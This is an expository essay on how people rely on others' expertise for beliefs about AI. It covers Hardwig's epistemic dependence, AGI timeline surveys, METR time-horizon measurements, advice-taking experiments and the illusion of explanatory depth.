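# How people rely on others' expertise for forecasts and decisions about AI

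## What it means to depend on others for beliefs about AI

Most beliefs about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on evidence that the believer has never seen. The engineers who train the newest systems and the researchers who test them each hold some of that evidence, and forecasters try to work out what it implies. Almost everyone else with a view, from a minister drafting a law to a student choosing a degree, has it because somebody told them. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief when other people have the evidence for it. People depend on others in this way for many ordinary beliefs. For example, few of the people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have read the studies. Beliefs about AI are a harder case mainly because they often concern events that have not happened yet, and because companies keep part of the evidence to themselves.

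### Hardwig's argument

The standard analysis of depending on others for beliefs comes from the philosopher John Hardwig. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) imagines a person A who has evidence for a proposition p, and a person B who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig thought B is rational in believing p, even if B has never carried out the inquiry, lacks the training or talent for it, or cannot judge or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig himself believed in relativity physics after what he described as a losing struggle with freshman calculus. He defended such beliefs by arguing that the alternative is absurd. A complex society holds far more relevant knowledge than any member could check, so if B is irrational, nearly everyone is, and people become less rational as their society learns more.

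B's reasons for believing p are odd because they concern A, whom B has grounds to think did the work, and not p itself. A chain of people who each trust the next must therefore end with someone who holds the evidence, or all their beliefs are unsupported. Many philosophers would object that a reliable witness's word is itself evidence for p. Hardwig anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he fell back on a weaker claim that he thought sufficient, that B's reasons depend logically on A's. The weaker claim is enough for the case of AI, where twenty people who repeat one laboratory's figure have no evidence beyond that laboratory's.

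Hardwig argued that Kant's advice to think for oneself is a romantic ideal, and that a person who followed it on every subject would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. A layperson can ask someone else how good an expert is, but then has to rely on that person's judgment. The layperson can also raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether the objections are any good. The layperson can still doubt the expert as a person, since the expert may have a stake in the answer, may be lying, or may be unwilling to contradict colleagues. Hardwig allowed that such doubts sometimes justify a refusal to defer. They matter more to outsiders than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument directly. This exception is often relevant to AI, because many of the best-informed speakers work for the companies whose products are in question.

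Hardwig's argument also has a condition. He wrote that an expert's view is less likely to be wrong where sustained inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling the matter. That condition plainly holds for whether a certain AI model can repair a certain program, but much less clearly for the year in which machines will match people at most intellectual work. Levy and Savulescu (2020) made a similar distinction in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*. They argued that non-specialists should defer on settled science, because many people with different skills have tried to disprove it, but that nobody owes the same deference on questions that have not been tested this way. Most forecasts about AI concern such unsettled questions.

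### Dividing the work of knowing

Experts depend on one another just as heavily. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different regions then divided the analysis. Many of the authors could not have explained how the team had reached a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either each of them can know something without having the evidence for it, or none of them may say "I know" and only the community may say "we know".

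This arrangement, in which people master different things and rely on each other for the rest, is usually called the division of cognitive labour. It needs no planning. Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, give the example of a couple in which one partner remembers the birthdays and the other the bills. They add that people who rely on others this way watch, mostly without noticing it, for signs that a source is incompetent or ill-disposed. They also point out that deference cannot be total, because if everyone deferred to everyone else, nobody would do the thinking.

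Deference means accepting a claim, or moving towards it, because someone else holds it and not because one has checked the reasons. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as a belief formed without deferring to what others believe. An all-things-considered view is what the same person believes after allowing for other people's opinions. Suppose a programmer looks at some test results and puts the chance of a certain advance by 2035 at 20%. She then learns that a panel she respects puts it at 40%, and moves to 30%. The 20% is her independent impression and the 30% is her all-things-considered view. She would do well to act on the 30%, but if she tells a friend "30%" without explanation, and the friend has also read the panel's forecast, the friend will count the panel's opinion twice.

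### What a forecast states

A forecast, strictly speaking, gives the probability of an event that someone can later check. Forecasters often give dates as a median year, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. That median can depend on a condition that readers overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people chosen for a record of accurate predictions across many subjects. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median year, assuming this happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039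 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The panel's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional, so the overall chance is lower. If one treats the panel's medians as a single person's forecast, which is a simplification, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050. It is 20% by 2039 and reaches 50% sometime in the late 2050s.

Probabilities can be good or bad even though no single outcome proves them wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the events she gives 70%, about 70% occur. The commonest measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

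Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 70% chance scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. One who gave each a 90% chance scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, so overconfidence leaves that forecaster with the same score as someone who answers 50% every time. The score can be calculated only once the outcomes are known, and no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet been confirmed.

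### Different definitions, different years

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, and the year depends heavily on the level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates three events that people treat as one: a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; businesses use it widely; and the effects show up in productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right, and may agree on every event in between.

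Forecasts about AI can depend heavily on how a survey question is worded. Sarma and colleagues at RAND report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". In one passage, they attribute the later date to the time that economic deployment takes. In another, they list the gap as an effect of how the question was framed. These explanations differ, and the second reflects less well on the respondents. The team also describe high-level machine intelligence in two ways, as machines outperforming humans at every task and as machines carrying out most professions as well as a typical human, so readers can't tell which of these the 2047 date refers to.

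The Forecasting Research Institute also defines AGI in two ways in one article. In the body, it defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote, it describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, without mentioning cost. Timelines still have meaning, but a listener learns very little from a year given without its definition. Definitions don't account for all of the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

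### Who can see what

Researchers and executives at AI companies are closest to the evidence because they can watch unreleased models at work and know how much computing power went into them. But their position can also distort their judgment. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, treated those answers as very weak evidence. It estimated that the company's overall pace of improvement on well-defined tasks had about doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

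Outside evaluators such as METR see only what they can test and what companies let them see. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, staff and results from unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to censor non-public information, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The public therefore cannot fully check this link in Hardwig's chain, and Infobae concludes that people must trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

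Academics can examine public models and published data, run their own experiments, and redo other people's statistics. Superforecasters usually have no private information about AI, but they have a forecasting record on other subjects. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from many users and can check how past ones turned out, but they need questions with checkable answers. Sarma and colleagues warn that this tends to make a platform's "AGI" easier to reach than the broader idea, which makes its forecast dates earlier. Official panels mostly read and debate research. They can be slow, and the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates by the end of that year. Some governments also have bodies that test models directly, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and these are better thought of as evaluators.

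Journalists learn from documents and from people who will talk to them. Chatbots draw on their training data and whatever they can look up, so they mostly pass on what other sources have said. Large language models wrote most of the RAND study's prose, and the human team found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to nonexistent papers in the drafts. Chatbots can also make their own forecasts, and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test to score them.

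The leaders of AI companies, who have the best view of the technology, do not agree with the wider field. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of what those leaders were warning about. The leaders may know something that the panel does not. They may also have reasons to talk up their technology. An outsider cannot settle this directly and has to judge the sources instead, a problem for which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a set of tests.

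### One claim, from measurement to listener

A listener might reasonably come to believe, based on research published in 2026, that AI will do a day's work by 2030. At each link between the research and the listener, the listener has to trust something different.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to complete self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It sets AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve relating their success to the time a human needs. A system's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Outsiders can check part of this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold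 jumps. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the public share of the tasks at about 15%, so most readers must trust that the rest are fair. They must also trust the human times, some of which are estimates rather than timings.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Anyone who uses these figures relies on METR's measurement, the institute's choice of experts, and the reasoning of several hundred people.

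In the institute's own heading for this result, experts predict that AI will complete eight-hour tasks "with 80% success by 2030" on METR's benchmark. The heading omits the even chance, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the 80% success rate for the experts' confidence. Press accounts put more people between the reader and the research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next set of results. MIT Technology Review wrote about them, and Newsroom America, a smaller news site, summarised that article in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). According to the summary, the original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, reported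 a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up since 2024. Someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect a difference, and would have to trust two sets of journalists as well as METR.

The claim reaches the listener as "a day's work", but the word "work" has changed its meaning along the way. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in eight hours than to a day of an experienced professional's job, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that performance on real work is well below the benchmark and falling further behind it, though he too relies on companies' accounts of themselves. Whoever is right, a listener who defers to the panel has good reason to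 believe only that in spring 2026 the median expert thought there was about an even chance that, by 2030, some AI model would succeed roughly four times in five on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

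## How far people defer to others about AI

People who hear a panel's forecast still have to decide how far to move their own views towards it. Some researchers have asked who people rely on when forming their views about AI. Others have shown people a stranger's estimate of some quantity and recorded how much they changed their own. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to combining these approaches when they told Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI by a certain year.

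### Whom forecasters named in 2022

In October 2022 Sam Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites with long-running discussions of AI risk, who they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Ninety-one people answered. The most common answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's own independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecast of advanced AI. Each was named at least twice as often as any other answer. Four other well-known writers on AI, Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, came next, well ahead of everyone else. The forecasting platform Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers ranked lower. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little but the same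 people stayed at the top.

These respondents relied more on a few people whose arguments they could read than on averages of many people's answers. One reader of the results thought they were right to neglect the expert surveys, since many of the researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting was not their job. Staff at the research group Epoch assigned their own weights to published timelines, and they trusted Metaculus more and Cotra less than Clarke's respondents did.

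The survey is weak evidence about people who didn't take it. Its respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent even the two forums. Clarke asked for names but not how much respondents relied on each, so someone who put "myself" first and Cotra second might have relied on her nearly as much as on their own judgment, or hardly at all. The line between deferring and judging for oneself is also vague. Someone who has read Cotra's forecast and checked a few of its assumptions could honestly call the resulting date hers or their own.

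Having a view of one's own also carries some prestige on these forums, which may have inflated the count for "myself". One LessWrong user later admitted to having perhaps been too eager to claim such a view. The user had really had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from a social circle in which many people deferred to the same few forecasters. Some of the less popular people on the list probably deferred to the more popular ones too, so there was more deference than the answers suggest. No well-known later survey repeats Clarke's question, and the people on the list have changed their published forecasts a good deal since 2022.

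### The public and local officials

Surveys of the wider public have mostly not asked whom people rely on for information about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists the topics of earlier surveys of Americans: awareness and use of AI, trust in the technology, views of the companies, attitudes to regulation, and expected dates and risks. Sources of information are not on the list. Large recent studies have a similar focus. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about their factual knowledge of AI and how they expected it to affect the economy.

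Some of this work measures trust, but usually in a general sense. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that trust in science was one of the factors associated with how worried people were about AI. They measured trust by asking about the effects of science on society, such as whether it lets people overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. A person could be optimistic on that scale and still think that AI researchers are poor forecasters. Palm and colleagues also describe a 2023 study that asked whether people trusted scientists and technology companies to develop AI responsibly. People who trusted the scientists more were more supportive of AI, and conservatives trusted the scientists less. This is closer to measuring deference, but it still covers only whether people trust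 AI developers to act responsibly, not whether they believe their predictions.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of a random sample of Swedes, with 1,026 replies. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to machines able to do all types of jobs as well as humans, and those who did tended to expect it more than 20 years away. At the time, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was 2031. This gap between the public and forecasters overstates their disagreement, because the Metaculus question sets an easier standard than "all types of jobs". It also doesn't show that Swedes had rejected the forecasters' view, since many had presumably never come across it.

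Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in the United States in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Asked whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position, 52% said no and 30% said yes. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict. Officials who feel uninformed have good reason to defer to others, but 57% of those surveyed thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they may not have been looking for advice. Hatz and colleagues did not ask where officials would go for advice.

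Many people may defer to politicians, with little regard for expertise. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, on polarised issues, people tend to adopt the views of their own party's leaders and pay less attention to the arguments. Battiston and colleagues observe that AI is not yet strongly polarising in advanced democracies, which is some reason to think party loyalty has influenced beliefs about AI less than beliefs about, say, climate change.

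### Measuring deference with numbers

Psychologists have a more exact method, the judge-adviser experiment. A participant (the "judge") first estimates some quantity. The experimenter then shows the participant another person's estimate (the advice) and asks for a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

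Suppose a woman expects human-level AI in 2060, hears that an adviser expects it in 2035, and changes her answer to 2050. She has moved 10 of the 25 years between their dates, so her weight of advice is 10/25, or 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the adviser's date.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students later saw each question again with their own first answer and another student's, drawn at random from a pool of 50. They were offered a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. In the Suez example, the student's first answer is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. The mean weight of advice across the study was 0.27, meaning that students moved on average 27% of the way toward the adviser's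 answer. In this case, that would bring the student to about 1885. The canal opened in 1869, so the student would have done better to move nearly halfway.

Other early experiments gave similar results. Yaniv cites a study by Harvey and Fischer in which people moved 20% to 30% of the way towards the adviser. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, named this tendency egocentric discounting. They also found that advisers gain a reputation quickly and may lose a good one more easily than they gain it. If this holds for people who make forecasts about AI, one conspicuous wrong forecast could reduce a forecaster's influence more than a correct one would increase it.

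The best overall figure comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023), which combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. The true figure is probably a little lower, because some studies with low weights appear to have gone unpublished, and because experimenters usually record a participant who moves away from the advice as having a weight of zero rather than a negative one. Age, sex and the individualism of the country made no detectable difference, although very few of the studies included children or old people.

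Participants' opinion of the adviser mattered more than any other factor Bailey and colleagues examined. The weight they gave advice averaged 0.48 when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. The accuracy of the advice had no separate effect. When participants knew nothing useful about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. The arrival of human-level AI is highly uncertain, so people might defer on it more than these averages suggest. However, in nearly all the experiments, participants dealt with an anonymous adviser only once, through a computer, whereas most people hear about AI from sources whose names they know.

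Responses also vary widely around the average weight. In Yaniv's study, students moved little or not at all in 58% of answers and most or all of the way to the adviser's estimate in 22%. Only a fifth of answers had weights of around a half. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, cite experiments in which close to half of all final answers were exactly the participant's own estimate or the adviser's.

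### How much weight advice deserves

A low weight is a mistake only if a higher one would have been more accurate. Bednarik and Schultze work out the best weight for two people whose errors are independent and centred on the truth. Call one's own typical error s1 and the adviser's s2 (strictly, these are standard deviations). If the adviser gets weight w, the final estimate is (1 − w) times one's own plus w times the adviser's. Because the two errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average squared error of the combination is

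(1 − w)² s1² + w² s2²

This is smallest when

w = s1² / (s1² + s2²)

If the two people are equally accurate, the best weight to put on the adviser's estimate is 0.5, so researchers often treat 0.5 as the rational weight to give a peer. If the adviser's typical error is half one's own, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The following figures apply the formula to someone whose typical error is 20 years and whose adviser's is 10.

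| Weight given to the adviser | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring the advice) | 20 years |
| 0.27 (mean in Yaniv's first study) | 14.8 years |
| 0.39 (average in the meta-analysis) | 12.8 years |
| 0.5 (splitting the difference) | 11.2 years |
| 0.8 (the best weight) | 8.9 years |
| 1 (adopting the advice) | 10 years |

With an adviser this good, replacing one's own estimate with the adviser's is better than taking advice in the usual way. But giving the advice even some weight brings a large part of the benefit. Yaniv found the same with students' real answers. Advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45. He then recalculated their answers with an extra 0.17 of weight on the advice, the average shortfall from the best weight, and the further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The advisers were fellow students, so neglecting their advice did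 less harm than neglecting experts' advice would.

In practice people don't know s1 and s2, so Bednarik and Schultze ask what happens when they misjudge their relative ability. If two people are equally accurate but one thinks the other's squared error is three times her own, she will give the other's view a weight of 0.25, close to what Yaniv measured. If the other person is the better adviser in the table and she overestimates her relative accuracy by the same factor, she will give the advice a weight of 0.57 and have a typical error of 10.3 years. This is worse than the ideal but still slightly better than a plain average. Rough weighting therefore works well when the gap in ability is large and people have some idea who is better, but a plain average is safer when the gap is small or hard to detect.

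The gap is very hard to measure for AI timelines, because most current forecasts of human-level AI give dates that are still in the future. A listener who gives an expert a weight of 0.8 is guessing that the expert's errors are about half the size of her own. The assumption that their errors are independent is also doubtful, since she may have formed her first view by reading the same people as the expert. Correlated errors can be a reason to defer more. If the errors of the two people in the table had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the adviser would rise to 1, because the other person's estimate would add nothing to the adviser's.

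### Why advice gets too little weight

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for the adviser's. A student who answers 1905 can remember why, but sees only the adviser's answer, "1830". If people weight opinions by the evidence they can recall, they will favour their own, and those who know more will do so more strongly. Consistent with this, the students whose first answers were more accurate gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others. Yaniv thinks vanity alone would not explain why the less knowledgeable students listened more.

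An experiment by Trouche and colleagues is evidence against this account. According to the thesis chapter *Context of advice*, they secretly swapped each participant's first estimate with the advice, and participants then discounted their own original answer in favour of the stranger's. Their reasons had not changed, so people must favour an estimate partly because they believe it is their own. People also combine other people's estimates well when their own is not among them. One remedy is therefore to hear the advice before settling on a number. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) point out that having a prior opinion does more harm when several advisers are available, because people give the other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them.

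That insensitivity to the number of advisers matters for AI, where the best available forecast is often a panel's median. If eight advisers are each as good as the listener and their errors are independent, the listener should give their average a weight of 8/9, or 0.89. A listener who treats the panel as a single opinion and gives it a weight of 0.39 loses much of the benefit of consulting it.

A third explanation is that discounting advice protects people from being misled. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a later chapter of the same thesis, argues that discounting looks irrational only if one considers the experiment by itself, because participants also live in a world where trusting too much can do them serious harm. The blog post *Decision-making for a social world* gives an evolutionary version of this argument, in which a person's own faculties work for that person's benefit,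 while other people may have reasons to deceive. This fits the finding that participants treat an adviser they know nothing about almost as warily as one they expect to be poor. Such wariness is unwarranted in a laboratory where the advice comes from other students with no reason to lie. It makes more sense when the adviser is selling an AI product, though people who discount all advice also discount it from advisers who have nothing to sell.

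People may also think they know more than they do. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, asked roughly 200 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off". They then showed participants a near-consensus, attributed either to 100 economists or to 100 members of the public. Participants moved towards the consensus in both cases, but not significantly further when it came from economists. On the statement about the gold standard, the average shift was 0.31 points on a five-point scale for economists and 0.13 for the public, a difference that a larger sample might have confirmed. Most participants (55%) said they trusted economists on economic policy, but they moved no more than the others. When Meyers and colleagues first made people try to explain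 in detail how such an economic issue works, they did begin to favour the economists' view over the public's. Surveys of trust in AI experts may therefore reveal very little about whether those experts would change people's minds.

### When people defer too much

The same experiments also contain many cases of the opposite error, giving advice too much weight. In work reviewed in *Context of advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave participants estimates labelled as the output of a random number generator. Such advice deserves no weight, but participants gave it about as much as they gave advice from people who were not described as experts. In a study by Gino, people relied more heavily on advice they had paid for than on the same advice when a coin toss gave it to them free.

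Titles can also have too much influence. *Context of advice* describes experiments by Önkal and colleagues on forecasts of share prices. Calling an adviser an expert had a substantial effect, while experience of the adviser's accuracy had a clear effect only in later tests. Together with the finding of Bailey and colleagues about perceived and actual accuracy, this suggests that people who defer on AI will often defer to the wrong person. They might easily give a weight of 0.5 or more to a confident speaker with an impressive post who has no forecasting record.

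Reasons should help people tell good advice from bad, but people sometimes seem to follow advice without them. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a chatbot's advice influenced people's moral judgments whether or not the chatbot gave an argument. It is odd to defer to a machine on moral questions, since it is not clear what would make it an expert. In an earlier experiment by Önkal and colleagues (2009), by contrast, people gave identical stock forecasts less weight when they thought the source was a statistical model instead of a human expert.

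How much people defer to others depends on the source. They tend to give too little weight to the views of strangers and large groups, and too much to sources that cost money or sound authoritative.

### Telling Americans when AI will arrive

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults to test how Americans respond to AI timelines (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, *The Journal of Politics*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machines could take over many kinds of work, including that of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The text gave the year as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group read no timeline. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were in these dates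 and how much they worried about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

The forecasts had very little effect. According to the university's summary, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who had read one worried slightly more about unemployment and perhaps expected automation somewhat sooner, but their expected dates and their support for any government response hardly changed. Only the group that read the 2060 forecast worried significantly more than the control group, although the theory behind the study, about how distance in time affects people's sense of risk, had suggested that a nearer date would alarm people more.

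The summary also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which seems to conflict with that result. Most likely, all three forecasts raised worry a little, but only the rise in the 2060 group was statistically significant. If so, people were reacting to hearing any forecast at all, and the year made no clear difference. Assuming equal groups, each had about 610 people, and a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang could therefore have missed a small effect of the year, but they would probably have detected a large one.

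One possible explanation is distrust. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This fits Yaniv's later studies, in which the more knowledgeable students gave advice close to their own estimates a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17. But the evidence on distance is mixed. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* argues that the early studies were not properly designed to show that influence declines steadily with distance. *Context of advice* reports later experiments in which moderately distant advice had the most influence, and one set in which the most distant advice did. Even so, a person who read in March 2024 that machines might replace teachers and nurses by 2026 had good reason to doubt it.

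Inattention is a weaker explanation, although people often skim online surveys and the text named no expert they might recognise. According to the summary, reading any of the timelines made people more aware of the risks of automation, so at least some of them took it in. Inattention also doesn't explain why the 2060 timeline had more effect than the 2026 one, unless that difference was due to chance.

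Menon and Zhang favour an explanation closer to settled belief and call Americans' views of automation "stubborn". *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, offers some support. It finds that a significant share of the public already has a theory of who will win and lose from AI, and sees it as a threat. One paragraph about a date is unlikely to change that view. By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, would also have heard similar predictions, and hearing one they had already absorbed would not change their views again.

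The experiment cannot distinguish distrust from settled belief, because Menon and Zhang did not test whether people found the forecasts credible. They also asked for dates only after people had read the text, so nobody can calculate each person's weight of advice. This matters because someone who already expected automation in 2045 should move their estimate earlier after reading a forecast of 2026 and later after reading one of 2060, and an average over the groups would hide both changes. The policy answers are even harder to interpret, since a person might accept the forecast and still oppose a basic income, or might have supported retraining all along.

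Distrust seems to better explain why people responded weakly to the dates 2026 and 2030, and settled belief why their views on policy stayed the same. But beliefs about AI can still change. In surveys of local officials by Hatz and colleagues, the share who expected AI's overall effect to be negative in the long run rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which let officials try the technology for themselves, though other events may also have contributed to the rise.

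## Why people overrate their own understanding

People who believe they already understand a subject have little reason to defer to others about it. That belief is often mistaken, especially when the subject is how something works. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the tendency to think one understands how something works in more detail than one can explain. For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zipper works and then be unable to say what the slider does to the teeth.

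### The original experiments

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes a study by Rozenblit and Keil. The study first taught participants to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they explained in writing how the item worked, step by step, and rated their understanding again. Each step had to lead to the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation, rating themselves again along the way.

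The first two ratings matter most. Participants gave lower ratings the second time, probably because they had tried to explain the item and found it harder than they expected, since nobody taught them anything or marked their work in between. Johnson and colleagues later used the figures from two of the paper's studies to calculate that ratings fell by 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would move an average rating below about 69% of the original ratings. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an article about people who take advice from chatbots, overstates this result by calling it a collapse in confidence. Half a standard deviation is a moderate drop, and participants still thought they understood something.

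When Rozenblit and Keil ran the same test on facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and stories such as film plots, people overrated themselves much less. This suggests that the illusion is not just general overconfidence. People can easily tell whether they can name a capital, but they can mistake a vague idea of how a can opener works for an explanation until they have to write it down. The evidence for this difference is stronger for procedures than for stories, since *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found the illusion for familiar film plots but not for common procedures.

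Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, raises the possibility that ratings might fall because of regression to the mean. Extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time because chance helped to produce them. But regression would push low ratings up as well as high ratings down, so it does not easily explain a fall in the average for items the experimenters had picked. It should also affect ratings of facts and procedures, which hardly moved. When Wilson's participants repeated the procedure a week later, their ratings fell by more than they had the first time, which regression does not predict.

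Some evidence also suggests that the drop in ratings reflects real ignorance. The Waterloo thesis used ChatGPT to grade participants' explanations. People whose explanations fell furthest short of their first ratings tended to lower those ratings most.

### Knowing what a thing does

One proposed cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. Anyone who has used a zipper knows that pulling the tab up closes it. Because that knowledge comes to mind easily, people can mistake it for knowing how the zipper works.

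Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested this idea by asking 329 undergraduates to rate how well they understood 41 devices. Half saw photographs of the devices whole, and the other half saw them with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces or a car with its bonnet open. Ratings averaged 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 when the parts were visible, and the gap appeared for every device except the spray bottle. In a second experiment, which used true-or-false questions instead of pictures, people who answered questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than those who answered questions about function.

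These results show that people rate their understanding lower after a reminder of the mechanism, but they are weaker evidence that the earlier ratings were mistaken. Zemla and Corral asked how well participants understood "how a ___ works", which in ordinary speech can mean how to operate it. A student who gave a stapler a 6 may have answered that question correctly. Rozenblit and Keil avoided most of this ambiguity by showing participants a worked example of a mechanical explanation before the first rating, and ratings still fell. They also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which have no function to confuse with a mechanism. The illusion was somewhat smaller there, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that confusing function with mechanism was a small factor.

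People may also overrate their understanding because they rarely have to explain anything. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) point out in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* that people carry out procedures far more often than they give explanations, so they get more practice at judging how well they know a procedure. Explanations also have no obvious end. A cook knows when the pasta is done, but someone explaining a refrigerator could stop at "it pumps the heat out" or go on to the physics of evaporation, and it is hard to judge in advance how far they could get.

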